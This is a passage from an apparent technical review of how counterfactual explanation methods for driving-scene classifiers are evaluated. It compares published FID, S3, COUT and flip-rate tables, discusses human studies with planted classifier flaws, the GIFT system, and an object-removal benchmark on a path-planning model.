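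Researchers could also use KID, a related distance without FID's error on small image sets. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) compares FID and KID on the same medical images. When the sets shrank from 600 images to 50, FID rose by a median of 29%, while KID stayed level.

sFID has a deeper limitation than set size. Splitting the dataset prevents an image from meeting its own original, but the copied pixels still come from a real camera. An altered street in which 99% of the pixels are genuine still looks genuine to Inception-v3, whatever the remaining 1% contains. sFID therefore reduces the advantage of copying without removing it. A score computed only on the altered regions would be more direct, though a traffic light ten pixels tall gives Inception-v3 very little to work with.

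Both scores also average over the whole set, so an image that an engineer would dismiss at once may barely change them. Suppose one altered image in a hundred contains an absurd object that shifts some feature by one standard deviation. The set's average for that feature moves by 0.01 standard deviations, which, when squared, contributes only 0.0001 of the feature's variance to the first term.

Guo and colleagues, whose MaskDiME also copies pixels, acknowledge that FID may be biased when large regions stay unmodified, but they still report it beside sFID, as is standard in the field. Small gaps between published values may also come from differences in image-resizing code. The review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes work by Parmar and colleagues, who found that different resizing code can lead to very different FID scores for the same images. A table that combines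 numbers from several papers may therefore include scores computed with different resizing code.

### Curves instead of single points

A method's scores depend on the weight of its distance term, but published tables normally show results for only one weight. For ACE, Jeanneret and colleagues chose the weight by looking at the resulting images, and settled on 0.001 for the ℓ1 distance and 0.1 for ℓ2. Giving every method the same weight would not make a comparison fair, because each method measures distance on its own scale.

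Zemni and colleagues ran OCTET, its style-only version and STEEX at several weights each and plotted the results separately for each of the four driving actions. The horizontal axis shows LPIPS, from about 0.40 to 0.50, and the vertical axis shows FID, from about 54 to 62. Each point is labeled with its success rate. Points closer to the lower left corner are better, as are success rates closer to 100%.

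Both versions of OCTET had lower FID than STEEX, and the style-only version also stayed closer to the query images than STEEX did. Zemni and colleagues treat the comparison between STEEX and the style-only version as the fair one, since neither can move objects. The full version's LPIPS values varied widely. At some weights it moved objects a lot, and at others its scores resembled those of the style-only version.

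Comparing LPIPS scores at different success rates can be misleading. Suppose method A scores 0.42 with 80% success, and method B scores 0.44 with 99%. If researchers raise B's distance weight until its success rate also falls to 80%, B may score 0.41, making it closer than A. Readers can see this on a curve of LPIPS against success rate, but not in a table with one row per method. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how many failures an engineer will accept.

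The problems with the scores remain in the plots. The lowest FID values are close to 53.3, the score of OCTET's plain reconstructions, so a curve's height still depends largely on the generator. The gap between the full and style-only versions partly reflects how LPIPS treats moved cars. Each curve also has only a handful of points, with no repeated runs to show how stable they are. Even so, the plots are a better basis for comparison than the single settings in the later tables for ACE and MaskDiME.

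### When the unfinished image scores higher

ACE's images contain visible artefacts until the refinement stage, so scoring them before and after it directly tests whether better explanations get better scores. A person would presumably choose the refined image, so it should also score better on a good set of metrics.

Jeanneret and colleagues compared unrefined and finished explanations on faces. On small portraits with smiles as the target, the unrefined images switched 99.82% of decisions and the finished ones 99.86%, so their flip rates were too close to distinguish them. On a different dataset of high-resolution portraits, the unrefined images scored higher on S3, at 0.9927 against 0.9876 for smiles and 0.9870 against 0.9417 for age. They also scored higher on Face Similarity for both attributes.

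The refinement probably lowers similarity because it turns faint marks inside the mask into a recognisable change, such as a wrinkle or a raised cheek. A more recognisable change is also larger in the comparison network's features. Similarity scores are higher for images closer to the original, so a change that a person can barely make out scores very high.

Other scores were better for the finished images. For smiles on the small portraits, refinement lowered FID from 1.87 to 1.27, sFID from 4.63 to 3.97, the number of changed attributes from 3.48 to 2.94, and Correlation Difference from 3.05 to 1.73. The full set of face measures therefore detected the problem, even though S3 and the flip rate did not. On driving scenes the two attribute measures are unavailable, so only FID and sFID remain to detect such artefacts.

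No one seems to have published this test on street scenes. Guo and colleagues also used portraits to test MaskDiME without its masks, and the resulting images had artefacts and an FID of 15.94, compared with 0.71 with the masks. The closest driving evidence is the OCTET test in which LPIPS improved slightly but far fewer decisions were preserved. That test used reconstructions, so it cannot show whether S3 would give ACE's unrefined street images better scores than the finished ones. Jeanneret and colleagues have released ACE's code and models, so other researchers could save the street images after the attack stage and score both versions.

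## Whether the published scores rank the methods

Most of the comparable scores for driving scenes come from the papers that introduced ACE, TIME and MaskDiME. Each paper uses nearly the same results table and adds rows for its own method. The tables below combine these results. Lower is better for FID and sFID, and higher is better for the other scores.

**BDD100k**

| Method | FID | sFID | S3 | COUT | Flip rate | Who ran the test |
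|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | 58.8 | – | – | – | 99.5% | Jacob and colleagues |
| DiME | 7.94 | 11.40 | 0.946 | 0.24 | 90.5% | Jeanneret and colleagues, ACE paper |
| ACE, ℓ1 | 1.02 | 6.25 | 0.997 | 0.75 | 99.9% | Jeanneret and colleagues, ACE paper |
| ACE, ℓ2 | 1.56 | 6.53 | 0.995 | 0.79 | 99.9% | Jeanneret and colleagues, ACE paper |
| TIME | 51.5 | 76.18 | 0.765 | 0.15 | 81.8% | Jeanneret and colleagues, TIME paper |
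| MaskDiME | 3.19 | 7.85 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 100% | Guo and colleagues |

**BDD-OIA**

| Method | FID | sFID | S3 | COUT | Flip rate | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 13.70 | 26.06 | 0.934 | 0.32 | 91.7% | Jeanneret and colleagues, ACE paper |
| ACE, ℓ1 | 2.09 | 22.13 | 0.998 | 0.74 | 99.9% | Jeanneret and colleagues, ACE paper |
| ACE, ℓ2 | 3.30 | 22.75 | 0.995 | 0.78 | 100% | Jeanneret and colleagues, ACE paper |
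| MaskDiME | 5.43 | 23.38 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 100% | Guo and colleagues |

DiME is the only older method that anyone reran for these tables. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, who designed it, tested it on street scenes for the ACE paper and copied the STEEX row from Jacob and colleagues. The TIME paper repeats the ACE paper's BDD100k rows, and Guo and colleagues ran only MaskDiME. The newer diffusion method of Oueslati and colleagues is not in the tables because they tested it only on portraits.

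The ranking of the methods depends on the metric. ACE with the ℓ1 distance has the best FID, sFID and S3 on both datasets, while MaskDiME has the best COUT. DiME is far ahead of STEEX on FID but nine points behind it on flip rate. Guo and colleagues call ACE's lead in FID and sFID slight, though MaskDiME's FID on BDD100k is three times that of ACE with ℓ1. ACE with ℓ2 also seems to beat MaskDiME on S3, but their table rounds MaskDiME's score to 0.99, and ACE's 0.9946 would round to the same figure.

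Adding a diversity score could reverse part of the ranking. Some papers measure diversity as the average LPIPS distance between several altered versions of one query image, which a method generates from different random noise. On 1,000 portraits, Guo and colleagues measured 0.214 for DiME, 0.040 for MaskDiME and 0.017 for ACE with ℓ1, the reverse of their order on S3. They argue that much of DiME's diversity comes from irrelevant changes in the background. Even so, an engineer may want several distinct explanations of one scene, and the driving tables don't include a diversity score.

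### The decision model, the images and the gradients

To rank the methods, researchers would have to run all of them on the same decision model and images, with the same access to the model and the same freedom to change the scene. They would also have to tune every method with similar care and repeat the runs to see how much the scores vary.

The published tests come closest to this standard on the decision model, since most of the rows use the shared classifier. The TIME paper describes a DenseNet121 with the same two answers, presumably the same network. OCTET is in neither table. Zemni and colleagues compared it only with STEEX and a style-only version of OCTET, on their four-answer classifier.

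It is less certain that the methods were scored on the same images. The tables omit the number of images behind each row, and FID includes only images that reached the target decision. That rule excludes 9.5% of the BDD100k images for DiME and 18.2% for TIME. In the TIME paper, Jeanneret and colleagues warn that comparing FID values "does not give any cues" when success rates differ greatly. Their warning concerns tests on portraits, but it also applies to their driving table.

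However, the missing images alone cannot explain TIME's high FID. In the test mentioned earlier, halving a set of 50,000 images raised FID by 0.66. If the error is proportional to $1/N$, shrinking a set from 10,000 images to 8,180 would add about 0.7, while TIME and ACE differ by 50 points. This estimate is rough because the test used other generators, but the effect would have to be about 70 times larger to explain the gap.

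TIME also works without the decision model's gradients, which every other method in the tables uses. It still switched 97.1% of smile decisions and 89.9% of age decisions on high-resolution portraits, compared with 81.8% of decisions on street scenes. Jeanneret and colleagues concluded from the driving result that general-purpose methods do not suit complex scenes.

The scores do not support this conclusion, since ACE is also a general-purpose method and has some of the best scores in the table. Jeanneret and colleagues, who produced ACE's scores, object instead to the narrow range of changes in its images, so they did not take the scores as proof that ACE explains a driving model well.

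The methods also use different amounts of computation. Jeanneret and colleagues estimated that one explanation of a portrait takes 98 trillion floating-point operations with TIME, 279 trillion with ACE and 1,004 trillion with DiME. With as much computation as DiME uses, TIME could make ten attempts at each image, which would probably raise its flip rate.

### Copied pixels

The FID scores largely reflect how much of the original photograph each method keeps. On BDD100k, the two methods that copy pixels, ACE and MaskDiME, score between 1.02 and 3.19, and DiME scores 7.94. STEEX and TIME, which redraw all or most of the scene, score above 50.

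Copying pixels from the original image can reverse a ranking by FID, where lower is better. On portraits with smiles as the target, ACE scores 3.21 with the stage that restores the original pixels and 26.1 without it, while TIME scores 10.98. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on street scenes.

For a fairer comparison, researchers could paste the original pixels back around the changed regions of STEEX's and TIME's images too, then check whether the decision model still gives the target decision. If it does not, the method relied on changes elsewhere in the scene.

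### Tuning

DiME's BDD100k scores come from settings that its designers chose for small portraits and then adapted to street scenes. Its flip rate stayed at 90.5%.

The generator may have been part of the problem. ACE needs little noise, so to save computation Jeanneret and colleagues trained its street-scene diffusion model on only the first 250 of 1,000 steps. If they used the same model for DiME, its usual starting point, step 60 of 200, corresponds to step 300, which the model had never learned to denoise. They started DiME at step 45 instead, which corresponds to step 225, just inside the trained range. If the model was shared, DiME's scores would partly reflect how well it runs on a generator built for ACE.

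Guo and colleagues also adjusted MaskDiME, multiplying its gradients by a factor they chose by looking at the resulting images. The factor is 8 for small portraits, 10 for larger ones, 14 for street scenes and 6.5 for ImageNet. The ACE paper does not list the settings its authors tried for DiME on street scenes, so readers cannot tell whether a similar factor would have helped. For ACE, Jeanneret and colleagues set the mask threshold separately for each dataset. They add that a user can adjust the settings for each image, and that a single configuration for everything is only a rough estimate.

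Oueslati and colleagues were more even-handed in their work on portraits. They tried five strengths for their own method and five for its rival, plotted flip rate against distance for all ten, and picked one setting for each method. Even with similar tuning, there was a trade-off, as the rival flipped slightly more decisions (99.8% against 97.9%) while their own method made smaller changes to the pixels.

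### Repeated runs

The scores in the two tables have no error bars, although diffusion methods start from random noise and produce a different image each time. For flip rates, we can still estimate the error from testing a limited number of images. At a flip rate of 90.5%, the standard error is 0.3 points for 10,000 images and 0.9 points for 1,000. The nine-point gap between DiME and ACE is much larger than either error.

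Other gaps are too small to trust. On BDD-OIA, the sFID scores of ACE with ℓ1, ACE with ℓ2 and MaskDiME are within about 0.6 points of each other, and neither paper reports how much sFID varies across the ten random splits. The unrounded flip rate of ACE with ℓ1 is 99.91%, which would be two failures among the 2,270 validation images, and another run could easily produce none or four.

### SAFE and its separate set of scores

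In *SAFE*, Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023) used the same two datasets but changed almost everything else. They object that STEEX changes only features that a user has selected, so it may miss the smallest change that would switch the output. SAFE instead uses a saliency map, computed from the decision model's gradients with Grad-CAM, a standard technique.

An image-translation network takes the query image, the saliency map and the target decision, and produces the altered image in one pass, without a search for each image. During training, a second network learns to distinguish altered images from photographs and to predict the decision model's labels. Its predictions push the first network towards images that match the target decision. The first network must also translate each altered image back into the original, which discourages needless changes.

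Samadi and colleagues add a penalty for changes outside the salient area:

$$L_{\text{fuse}} = \big\lVert (x^q - x') \odot (1 - s) \big\rVert_1$$

Here $s$ is the saliency map, with values near 1 where Grad-CAM finds the strongest influence on the output. The penalty for the same change is nine times as large at a pixel where $s$ is 0.1 as at one where it is 0.9. SAFE's explanations therefore depend on the map's quality. If Grad-CAM misses the object that matters, the penalty makes the network less likely to change it.

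The decision model is a ResNet50 with two possible answers, and it takes images of 256 by 128 pixels, a quarter of the usual area. The baselines are StarGAN and AttentionGAN, general image-translation networks that none of the other driving papers discussed here uses. Samadi and colleagues trained them on the decision model's outputs. Besides FID and LPIPS, they report proximity (the average size of the pixel changes), sparsity (how far the changes spread beyond a small set of features) and validity (the flip rate). Lower scores are better on every metric except validity.

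| Method | FID | LPIPS | Proximity | Sparsity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 19.31 | 0.117 | 0.039 | 0.999 | 56.4% |
| AttentionGAN | 28.90 | 0.196 | 0.009 | 0.574 | 55.1% |
| SAFE, penalty weight 1 | 28.45 | 0.204 | 0.021 | 0.413 | 93.8% |
| SAFE, penalty weight 5 | 29.21 | 0.225 | 0.026 | 0.409 | 91.4% |

StarGAN has the best FID and LPIPS but fails to switch 44% of the decisions, so ranking the methods by realism and perceptual closeness would favor one that often fails to produce a counterfactual. When Samadi and colleagues raised the penalty weight from 1 to 5, LPIPS and proximity both got worse and sparsity improved by only 0.004, which does not support their claim that a heavier penalty keeps the altered image closer to the original. They averaged five runs with different random seeds but do not report the spread, so these small differences may be due to chance.

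A second table compares SAFE with STEEX and OCTET, using scores that Samadi and colleagues attribute to those methods' papers. It lists an FID of 61.35 and a validity of 97.3% for STEEX, whereas the ACE paper lists copied values of 58.8 and 99.5%. The figures in the SAFE paper lie within the range of the curves that Zemni and colleagues drew for their four-answer classifier, so they probably come from those curves. SAFE's FID is about half that of STEEX or OCTET, and Samadi and colleagues conclude that its images are more realistic. But the classifier and the image size both differ, and either could affect the score.

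SAFE's example images contain large, visible changes. In one, the car ahead fades away and the output changes from "Stop" to "Go". In another, a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle fade while a street sign becomes a green traffic light. The second image produces the target decision, but a person cannot tell from it which of the three changes was necessary.

### Failures that the shared tests exposed

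The common datasets and scores have still revealed serious weaknesses, including some in DiVE that tests on small portraits alone would have missed. DiVE did reasonably well on small portraits with smiles as the target, with an FID of 29.4, and a face-recognition network matched 97.3% of the altered faces to the originals. On high-resolution portraits, its FID rose to 107.0 and most of the altered faces no longer matched. On BDD100k, it produced only the grey images described earlier.

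A grey image is obvious without a score, so it was mainly the choice of dataset that exposed this failure. The scores are more useful for failures that a few selected examples might hide. TIME's S3 of 0.765 on BDD100k, compared with at least 0.946 for the other methods with an S3 score, shows that its images typically changed a lot. The shared classifier also helps, because a low flip rate cannot then be due to a decision model that is harder to switch.

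### Which comparisons hold

The two versions of ACE allow the most controlled comparison, because one team ran both with the same classifier and generator. On both datasets, ℓ1 gives closer images and ℓ2 gives a higher COUT. These differences are consistent but small, and the two versions also used different mask thresholds.

ACE's advantage over DiME is also credible for flip rate and COUT, where the gaps are large on both datasets. However, this result applies only to the version of DiME that its designers adapted to street scenes, which may have used an unsuitable generator. The FID gap is weaker evidence because ACE copies pixels and DiME does not.

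Neither ACE nor MaskDiME is better overall. Both restore original pixels and use gradients. Based on the scores, ACE seems to change the image less, while MaskDiME's changes seem to switch the classifier's output sooner. A higher FID may even result from a change that people can see, such as the clearer traffic lights that Guo and colleagues report.

TIME did worse on BDD100k than the methods that use gradients, by margins that none of the missing controls seems likely to reverse. TIME is the only black-box method in the table, so its result does not show that black-box methods in general are unsuitable for driving scenes. SAFE switches far more decisions than its two baselines, but its scores cannot be used to rank it against STEEX or OCTET. STEEX cannot be ranked against the diffusion methods either, because its flip rate is close to that of the best of them and FID mostly measures how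 much they copy.

Two strong candidates, RCSB and OCTET, are missing from the driving tables. RCSB, a diffusion method that edits only inside a fixed region, has an FID of 8.0 on the sorrel and zebra images of ImageNet, compared with 32.5 for MaskDiME, but Guo and colleagues list no driving scores for it. None of these papers tests OCTET against a diffusion method on the same classifier.

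## Tests with a planted flaw and human participants

None of the scores in the published tables measures whether a person learns anything true about the decision model. To measure that, researchers need to know at least part of what the model responds to. They don't know this for an ordinary trained network, but they can train a known fault into the model. Penzel (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property*, tied fur colour to the label in a set of cat and dog photographs, then checked whether the explanation method identified fur colour as a cause of the output.

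When researchers plant a flaw in a driving classifier, they know only one of the features that may affect its decisions. A classifier trained to respond to parked vans may still respond to traffic lights, so an altered image with a green light and unchanged vans can correctly explain one decision. But if a method explains hundreds of decisions and never changes the vans, it has probably missed the flaw. The test also requires that the network learned the flaw during training, because a faithful explanation would leave out a pattern the network ignored.

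### A Turn Right classifier that reacts to cars on the left

Zemni and colleagues tested OCTET with human participants, using a classifier with a planted flaw. They trained the classifier on BDD-OIA to predict whether the car can turn right, and made it respond to cars on either side of the road, although only obstacles on the right should matter. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024) later reused this classifier in *GIFT* and described how the flaw was planted. In the training set, every image with vehicles on the left was labelled "cannot turn right", as were the images in which the turn really was impossible.

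If the relabelling was done exactly as described, it links more than cars on the left to the output. Xu and colleagues chose crowded scenes for BDD-OIA, so the images still labelled "can turn right" probably had less traffic. The classifier may have learned to respond to heavy traffic in general, including cars on the left. Zemni and colleagues do not report how often a car on the left changes the trained classifier's output.

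### Predicting the classifier's output

Zemni and colleagues measured people's understanding of the model by simulatability, a person's ability to predict the model's output on new inputs. They adapted a protocol that Fel and colleagues published in 2022 to test whether saliency maps are useful to people. Scoring simulatability requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings, because researchers only compare a person's guesses with the model's outputs.

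Forty volunteers familiar with deep learning were randomly assigned to two groups of 20 and filled in an online form. In the observation phase, everyone saw 16 road images with the classifier's decision on each, and one group also saw an OCTET counterfactual explanation for every decision. Both groups then had to guess the classifier's decision on 12 new images without explanations.

Zemni and colleagues balanced the images without telling the participants. Each set contained equal numbers of turns that the classifier rightly allowed, rightly ruled out, wrongly allowed and wrongly ruled out, so the 12 test images included three of each. A participant who judged every street correctly, and assumed that the classifier did too, would match it on six of the 12. Someone who always answered "can't turn right" would also get six. To do reliably better than 50%, a participant had to learn something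 about the classifier's mistakes.

The group with explanations predicted 70% of the decisions correctly (an average of 8.4 images out of 12), and the control group predicted 52.5% (6.3 images). An unpaired t-test gave a p-value of 0.0028. Assuming a standard two-sided test, that p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 29 percentage points for the difference. The explanations very probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Seeing 16 images with their decisions barely helped the control group.

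Zemni and colleagues drew five different sets of 28 images and made a version of the form from each, because a single set might be unusually easy or revealing. Both groups used the same five versions. Each group had 20 people, so only about four people per group saw each version, which is too few to tell whether the explanations helped with every set.

The 70% figure would not apply to ordinary traffic. Half of the test images were classifier errors, presumably a much larger share than in the whole dataset. On a typical set of images, a person with no insight into the classifier could do well just by judging the scene correctly.

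### Who mentioned the left side

After the 12 predictions, the participants judged one more image, the same for everyone, and wrote down the reasons for their guess. They also described any particular behaviour and any problem they had noticed in the classifier. Zemni and colleagues counted a participant as having found the flaw if their answers contained the word "left". Thirteen of the 20 people shown explanations (65%) used the word, and nobody in the control group did. If the explanations had made no difference, the chance of all 13 mentions falling in the explanation group would be about six in a million.

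The OCTET paper reproduces the participants' answers, so readers can judge what the word count measures. Most of the 13 described the flaw clearly. One described the behaviour correctly but wrongly guessed that the training images had been mirrored without a matching change to the labels.

Other answers fit the scoring less well. One participant listed cars on the left and right as influences on the decision, but reported only one problem, that the classifier ignored the space on the right. This answer was counted as detecting the fault, though the participant may not have seen the influence of those cars as a fault. Another participant wrote that the classifier looks for "a car within a radius" and got no credit, although a classifier that reacts to cars on both sides behaves much like that. Independent raters who did not know which group an answer came from could have handled such cases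 better than a keyword. Still, reclassifying a few answers would not close a gap of 13 to none.

People in the control group also had theories. Several blamed double yellow lines, others the distance to the car ahead, and one the lighting. Some of these theories may be correct, since the classifier learned more than the planted flaw. One participant complained that "turn right" could mean either turning or changing lanes, an ambiguity that comes from BDD-OIA.

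### How far the result reaches

The control group saw no explanations, so the study supports the claim that OCTET's explanations help, but not that they help more than STEEX, ACE or a saliency map would.

Even in the comparison with no explanation, some of the benefit may have come from seeing more examples. Each counterfactual explanation is an additional image with a known output, so the OCTET group saw 32 examples of the classifier's behaviour and the other group saw 16. A control group could receive 16 extra photographs with the classifier's decisions, ideally the most similar real photographs for which it gives the opposite output. If the OCTET group still did better, the benefit would have to come from the small, targeted changes.

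The choice of flaw also matters for any future comparison between methods. OCTET can add a car on the left or move one closer, which are the changes needed to reveal this flaw. STEEX can only restyle cars that are already there, so it would be at a disadvantage. If the planted flaw were instead a response to the colour of parked cars, STEEX could reveal it too. Zemni and colleagues tested one classifier with one flaw, but a fair comparison would need several classifiers with flaws in colour, position, the presence of objects and the appearance of the road.

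Comparing methods by detection rate would also require more participants. With 20 participants, a detection rate of 65% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43% to 82%. Researchers would need about 96 participants per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a method with a 65% rate from one with a 45% rate.

The participants' knowledge of deep learning also limits the result. People with this background know that classifiers pick up accidental patterns, and the form prompted participants to report unexpected behaviour. A safety inspector without that background might assume from the same images that the classifier's response to cars on the left was justified. But the sample is reasonable for engineers who debug driving models, who are the most likely users of these explanations.

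### Automatic bias tests on faces

Researchers who explain face classifiers had already used planted flaws, but they checked the explanations with a network instead of human participants. According to Zemni and colleagues, they train a classifier on portraits in which two attributes, such as smiling and age, are artificially correlated, so the classifier may use age as a cue for smiling. An explanation method then alters portraits to switch the "smile" output, and an oracle network, like the one that counts changed attributes, checks whether the apparent age changes too. If the two attributes change together, the method has exposed the planted flaw.

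A test like this can cover thousands of images and rank several methods in an afternoon. Zemni and colleagues object that it leaves out the person who has to read the explanations. An oracle can detect that a face has aged slightly while a person notices only the smile, especially if the person has no reason to suspect that age matters. In their own study, seven of the 20 participants who were given explanations never mentioned the left side, which they cite as evidence that information can be present in the images and still go unnoticed.

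The study does not fully establish this, because Zemni and colleagues do not report how many of the 16 explanations in each form involved a car on the left. If 12 did, the seven participants overlooked plain evidence, but if only two did, the explanations were part of the problem. Researchers could use an object detector to count such explanations in each of the five forms, then check whether participants detected the flaw more often as the count rose.

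The automatic test and the human test complement each other. People can't find a flaw in images that don't contain it, so a method that fails the oracle's check is not worth testing on people. Passing the check doesn't show that people can find the flaw, and the oracle can also make mistakes.

### Classifiers that see part of the image

Jacob and colleagues obtained known behaviour differently, by limiting the part of the image available to the decision model. They trained three classifiers to decide whether a portrait shows a young person, masking everything in the training images except the top band for one, the middle band for another and the bottom band for the third. They then used STEEX to explain all three.

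The explanations differed between the classifiers, as they should. STEEX mainly changed hair colour for the top-band classifier, wrinkles for the middle one, and facial hair and the neck for the bottom one. Jacob and colleagues also measured how far each region's style vector moved on average over the validation set. The vectors for different regions have different scales, so the researchers compared each region's movement with its average across the three classifiers.

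| Visible band | Regions that changed most, relative to the average | Regions that changed least |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Hat, hair, background | Necklace, eyes, lips |
| Middle | Nose, glasses, eyes | Necklace, neck, hat |
| Bottom | Neck, necklace, clothes | Eyes, brows, glasses |

Jacob and colleagues hope that classifiers with known behaviour can become a basis for measuring how interpretable an explanation method is. Their results show that the idea is workable, but they cover only STEEX and so do not compare methods.

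One advantage of a mask over a planted flaw is that researchers know what the classifier cannot use, provided the mask stays in place when the classifier runs. When they plant a flaw in the labels, they have to hope that the classifier learned it. For example, a classifier that sees only the top of a portrait cannot respond to a necklace, so any change to the necklace is superfluous.

Researchers could build a driving version by training one classifier on the left half of the street and another on the right half. With $B$ for the set of visible pixels, $r$ for the reconstruction and $x'$ for the altered image, a simple score would be the share of the change that falls where the classifier sees nothing:

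$$\text{misplaced change} = \frac{\sum_{p \notin B} |x'_p - r_p|}{\sum_{p} |x'_p - r_p|}$$

Using the reconstruction as the baseline keeps the generator's errors out of the score. If an explanation changes pixel values by a total of 500 and 100 of that is in the hidden half, the score is 0.2. This test needs no participants or oracle, but it measures only where the changes are. An adversarial example with imperceptible noise only in the visible half would score a perfect 0. MaskDiME would also pass almost automatically, because hidden pixels have no gradient and would not enter its mask.

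### The flawed classifier used again

Participants in the OCTET study had to compare pairs of busy scenes and work out a pattern for themselves. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues tried to automate this in GIFT, and tested whether their system would find the flaw in the same Turn Right classifier.

GIFT starts from OCTET explanations of many images. A vision-language model describes what changed between each photograph and its altered version. A language model then receives all the descriptions, along with which way each decision switched, and proposes general rules. Its input labels the decisions only as 0 and 1, without their meanings. For this classifier it listed 13 candidate rules, involving features such as wet roads, red traffic lights, many buildings and dense traffic in the left lane.

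Most of these candidates were wrong or irrelevant, so GIFT tests them. It first checks how strongly each one correlates with the classifier's output on real images, and drops those with a weak link. For the remaining ones, an image-editing model adds the feature to photographs without it and removes it from photographs that have it. With $x_i^{+}$ and $x_i^{-}$ for the versions of photograph $i$ with and without the feature, and $M$ equal to 1 for "cannot turn right" and 0 otherwise, the causal concept effect is

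$$\text{CaCE} = \frac{1}{N}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(M(x_i^{+}) - M(x_i^{-})\big)\right|$$

A value of 0 means that the feature has no consistent effect, and 1 means that it controls the output completely. Three candidates reached this stage:

| Candidate explanation of "cannot turn right" | Correlation score | Causal concept effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 7.7 | 51% |
| Dense traffic in the left lane | 10.3 | 45% |
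| Dense traffic close to the car | 14.0 | 27% |

The second row shows the planted flaw. Its effect of 45% is evidence, missing from the OCTET paper, that the trained classifier reacts to vehicles on the left. The maximum possible effect is usually below 100%, so 45% is not necessarily low for a fault present throughout the training labels. For example, if the classifier outputs "cannot turn right" on 40 of 100 photographs for other reasons, changes in the left lane cannot switch those outputs, and the effect cannot exceed 60%.

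Zablocki and colleagues consider the other two explanations reasonable for a driving classifier, but the top one may partly reflect the planted flaw. An edit that adds dense traffic will often put cars on the left, and the relabelled training set may have taught the classifier to treat busy streets in general as closed to right turns. Adding cars only on the right, and then only on the left, would separate these two effects.

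The researchers also tested GIFT on simpler images, where they could plant the entire rule. They trained 12 classifiers on computer-generated scenes of coloured objects, each with a task such as detecting a yellow rubber object. GIFT ranked the true rule first for 11 of them. The causal concept effects of those rules ranged from 24% to 72%, even though the classifiers were at least 96% accurate, which suggests that 45% for a single flaw in a street scene is substantial. The test left out rules about shape and size because the network that described the changes could not put them into words.

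Two further experiments indicate that the counterfactual explanations were necessary. When a language model had to guess biases from the task alone, it did not suggest the left lane. It also failed when given separate descriptions of the two images instead of a description of what had changed between them. On driving scenes, the system needed about 20 image pairs, slightly more than the 16 that each participant saw in the OCTET study. These figures come from the first version of the paper. Zablocki and colleagues published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

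In his lecture slides, Zablocki lists detection rates of 0% without explanations, 65% with counterfactual explanations and 100% with GIFT. The first two are percentages of 20 people, but he gives no number of participants for the third. The 100% may mean only that GIFT's output mentions the left lane. A reader would still have to recognise that one of three plausible statements about traffic describes a fault. Researchers could obtain a comparable figure by giving GIFT's list to a third group and having them fill in the same form.

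## Benchmarks that fix the change in advance

GIFT's final tests reverse the usual procedure, because they start from a chosen change and measure the response. Some newer benchmarks consist entirely of such tests. With $M$ for the decision model, $x^q$ for the query image and $x'$ for the version with the chosen change, each test produces a response

$$R = D\big(M(x'),\, M(x^q)\big)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, for example the distance in metres between two planned paths.

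The main advantage of fixing the change in advance is that researchers know what caused any difference in the model's output. If the edit altered only one pedestrian, any change in the output beyond random variation is due to that pedestrian. An unchanged output is also informative because it shows that the model did not respond to the edit, whereas a failed search may only mean that the search missed a counterfactual that exists. Researchers can also give the same image pairs to every model, and they need only the models' outputs.

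Benchmarks that fix the change in advance do not search for the smallest sufficient change. Removing a whole car may alter the planned path when switching off its brake lights would have been enough. These benchmarks also test only changes that their designers thought of, and few designers would have thought of coloured gleams on façades. If two red lights hang over a junction, removing either one may have no effect because the other is still there.

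### Removing one object at a time

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA model that plans a car's path from camera images. Their benchmark, Counter-nuScenes, uses street scenes from nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. From each scene, they took the front-camera frame with the most detected objects, and they kept 210 frames, each with 6 to 32 objects. One network detected the objects and another traced their outlines. A Gemini image-editing tool then removed one object at a time and filled the gap with plausible background (inpainting). This produced 3,062 pairs of images.

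For each image, Alpamayo 1 samples $K$ possible paths, each with $T$ future positions. Panda and colleagues average the $K$ paths into a mean path $\bar p$ and compare the mean paths for the original and the edited image:

$$\text{AD} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert \bar p^{\,\text{var}}_t - \bar p^{\,\text{orig}}_t \big\rVert_2, \qquad \text{FD} = \big\lVert \bar p^{\,\text{var}}_T - \bar p^{\,\text{orig}}_T \big\rVert_2$$

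Average deviation (AD) is the mean gap between the two paths, and final deviation (FD) is the gap at the last position. If the gaps at four successive positions are 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 metres, AD is 0.5 metres and FD is 1.2 metres. Neither score depends on what the human driver did, so a large value means the model is sensitive to the object, which may be good or bad.

These are the results for the five main types of object, ranked within each scene by AD:

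| Object removed | Number | Share of all objects | Share of scenes in which it ranks first | Mean AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 1.5% | 4.3% | 0.663 m |
| Truck | 183 | 6.0% | 14.3% | 0.505 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 17.3% | 19.5% | 0.482 m |
| Person | 604 | 19.7% | 22.9% | 0.458 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 51.1% | 37.1% | 0.348 m |

Cars rank first most often, but less often than expected from their numbers, while buses and trucks rank first more than twice as often as expected. Size seems to matter, since the top-ranked object covers 38,706 pixels on average and the second-ranked one 13,932. This is partly desirable, because a truck ahead restricts where a car can go. But removing a truck also replaces a large part of the picture, and the model may be responding to the repainted area. Panda and colleagues chose inpainting over black boxes to reduce this problem, but they don't report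 repainting an equally large patch of empty road or building, which would test for it directly.

Traffic lights have a large effect for their size, and the effect depends on their colour. Removing a red light shifted the path by an average of 0.758 metres and the final position by 2.241 metres, compared with 0.229 and 0.672 metres for a green light. This makes sense because removing a red light may remove the reason to stop, while a car with a green light can usually still go without it. The colour detection worked for only 119 of the 531 lights. The figure for red lights may also understate their influence, because a second red light often remains in view.

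Panda and colleagues tested the model under unusual conditions, giving it a single still image from the front camera and completely black images for the other cameras. The black images ensure that a removed car isn't still visible in another view. But they are also the kind of unnatural input that the inpainting was meant to avoid, and the model may rely more on the front camera when it has no other view. The results may therefore not carry over to normal driving.

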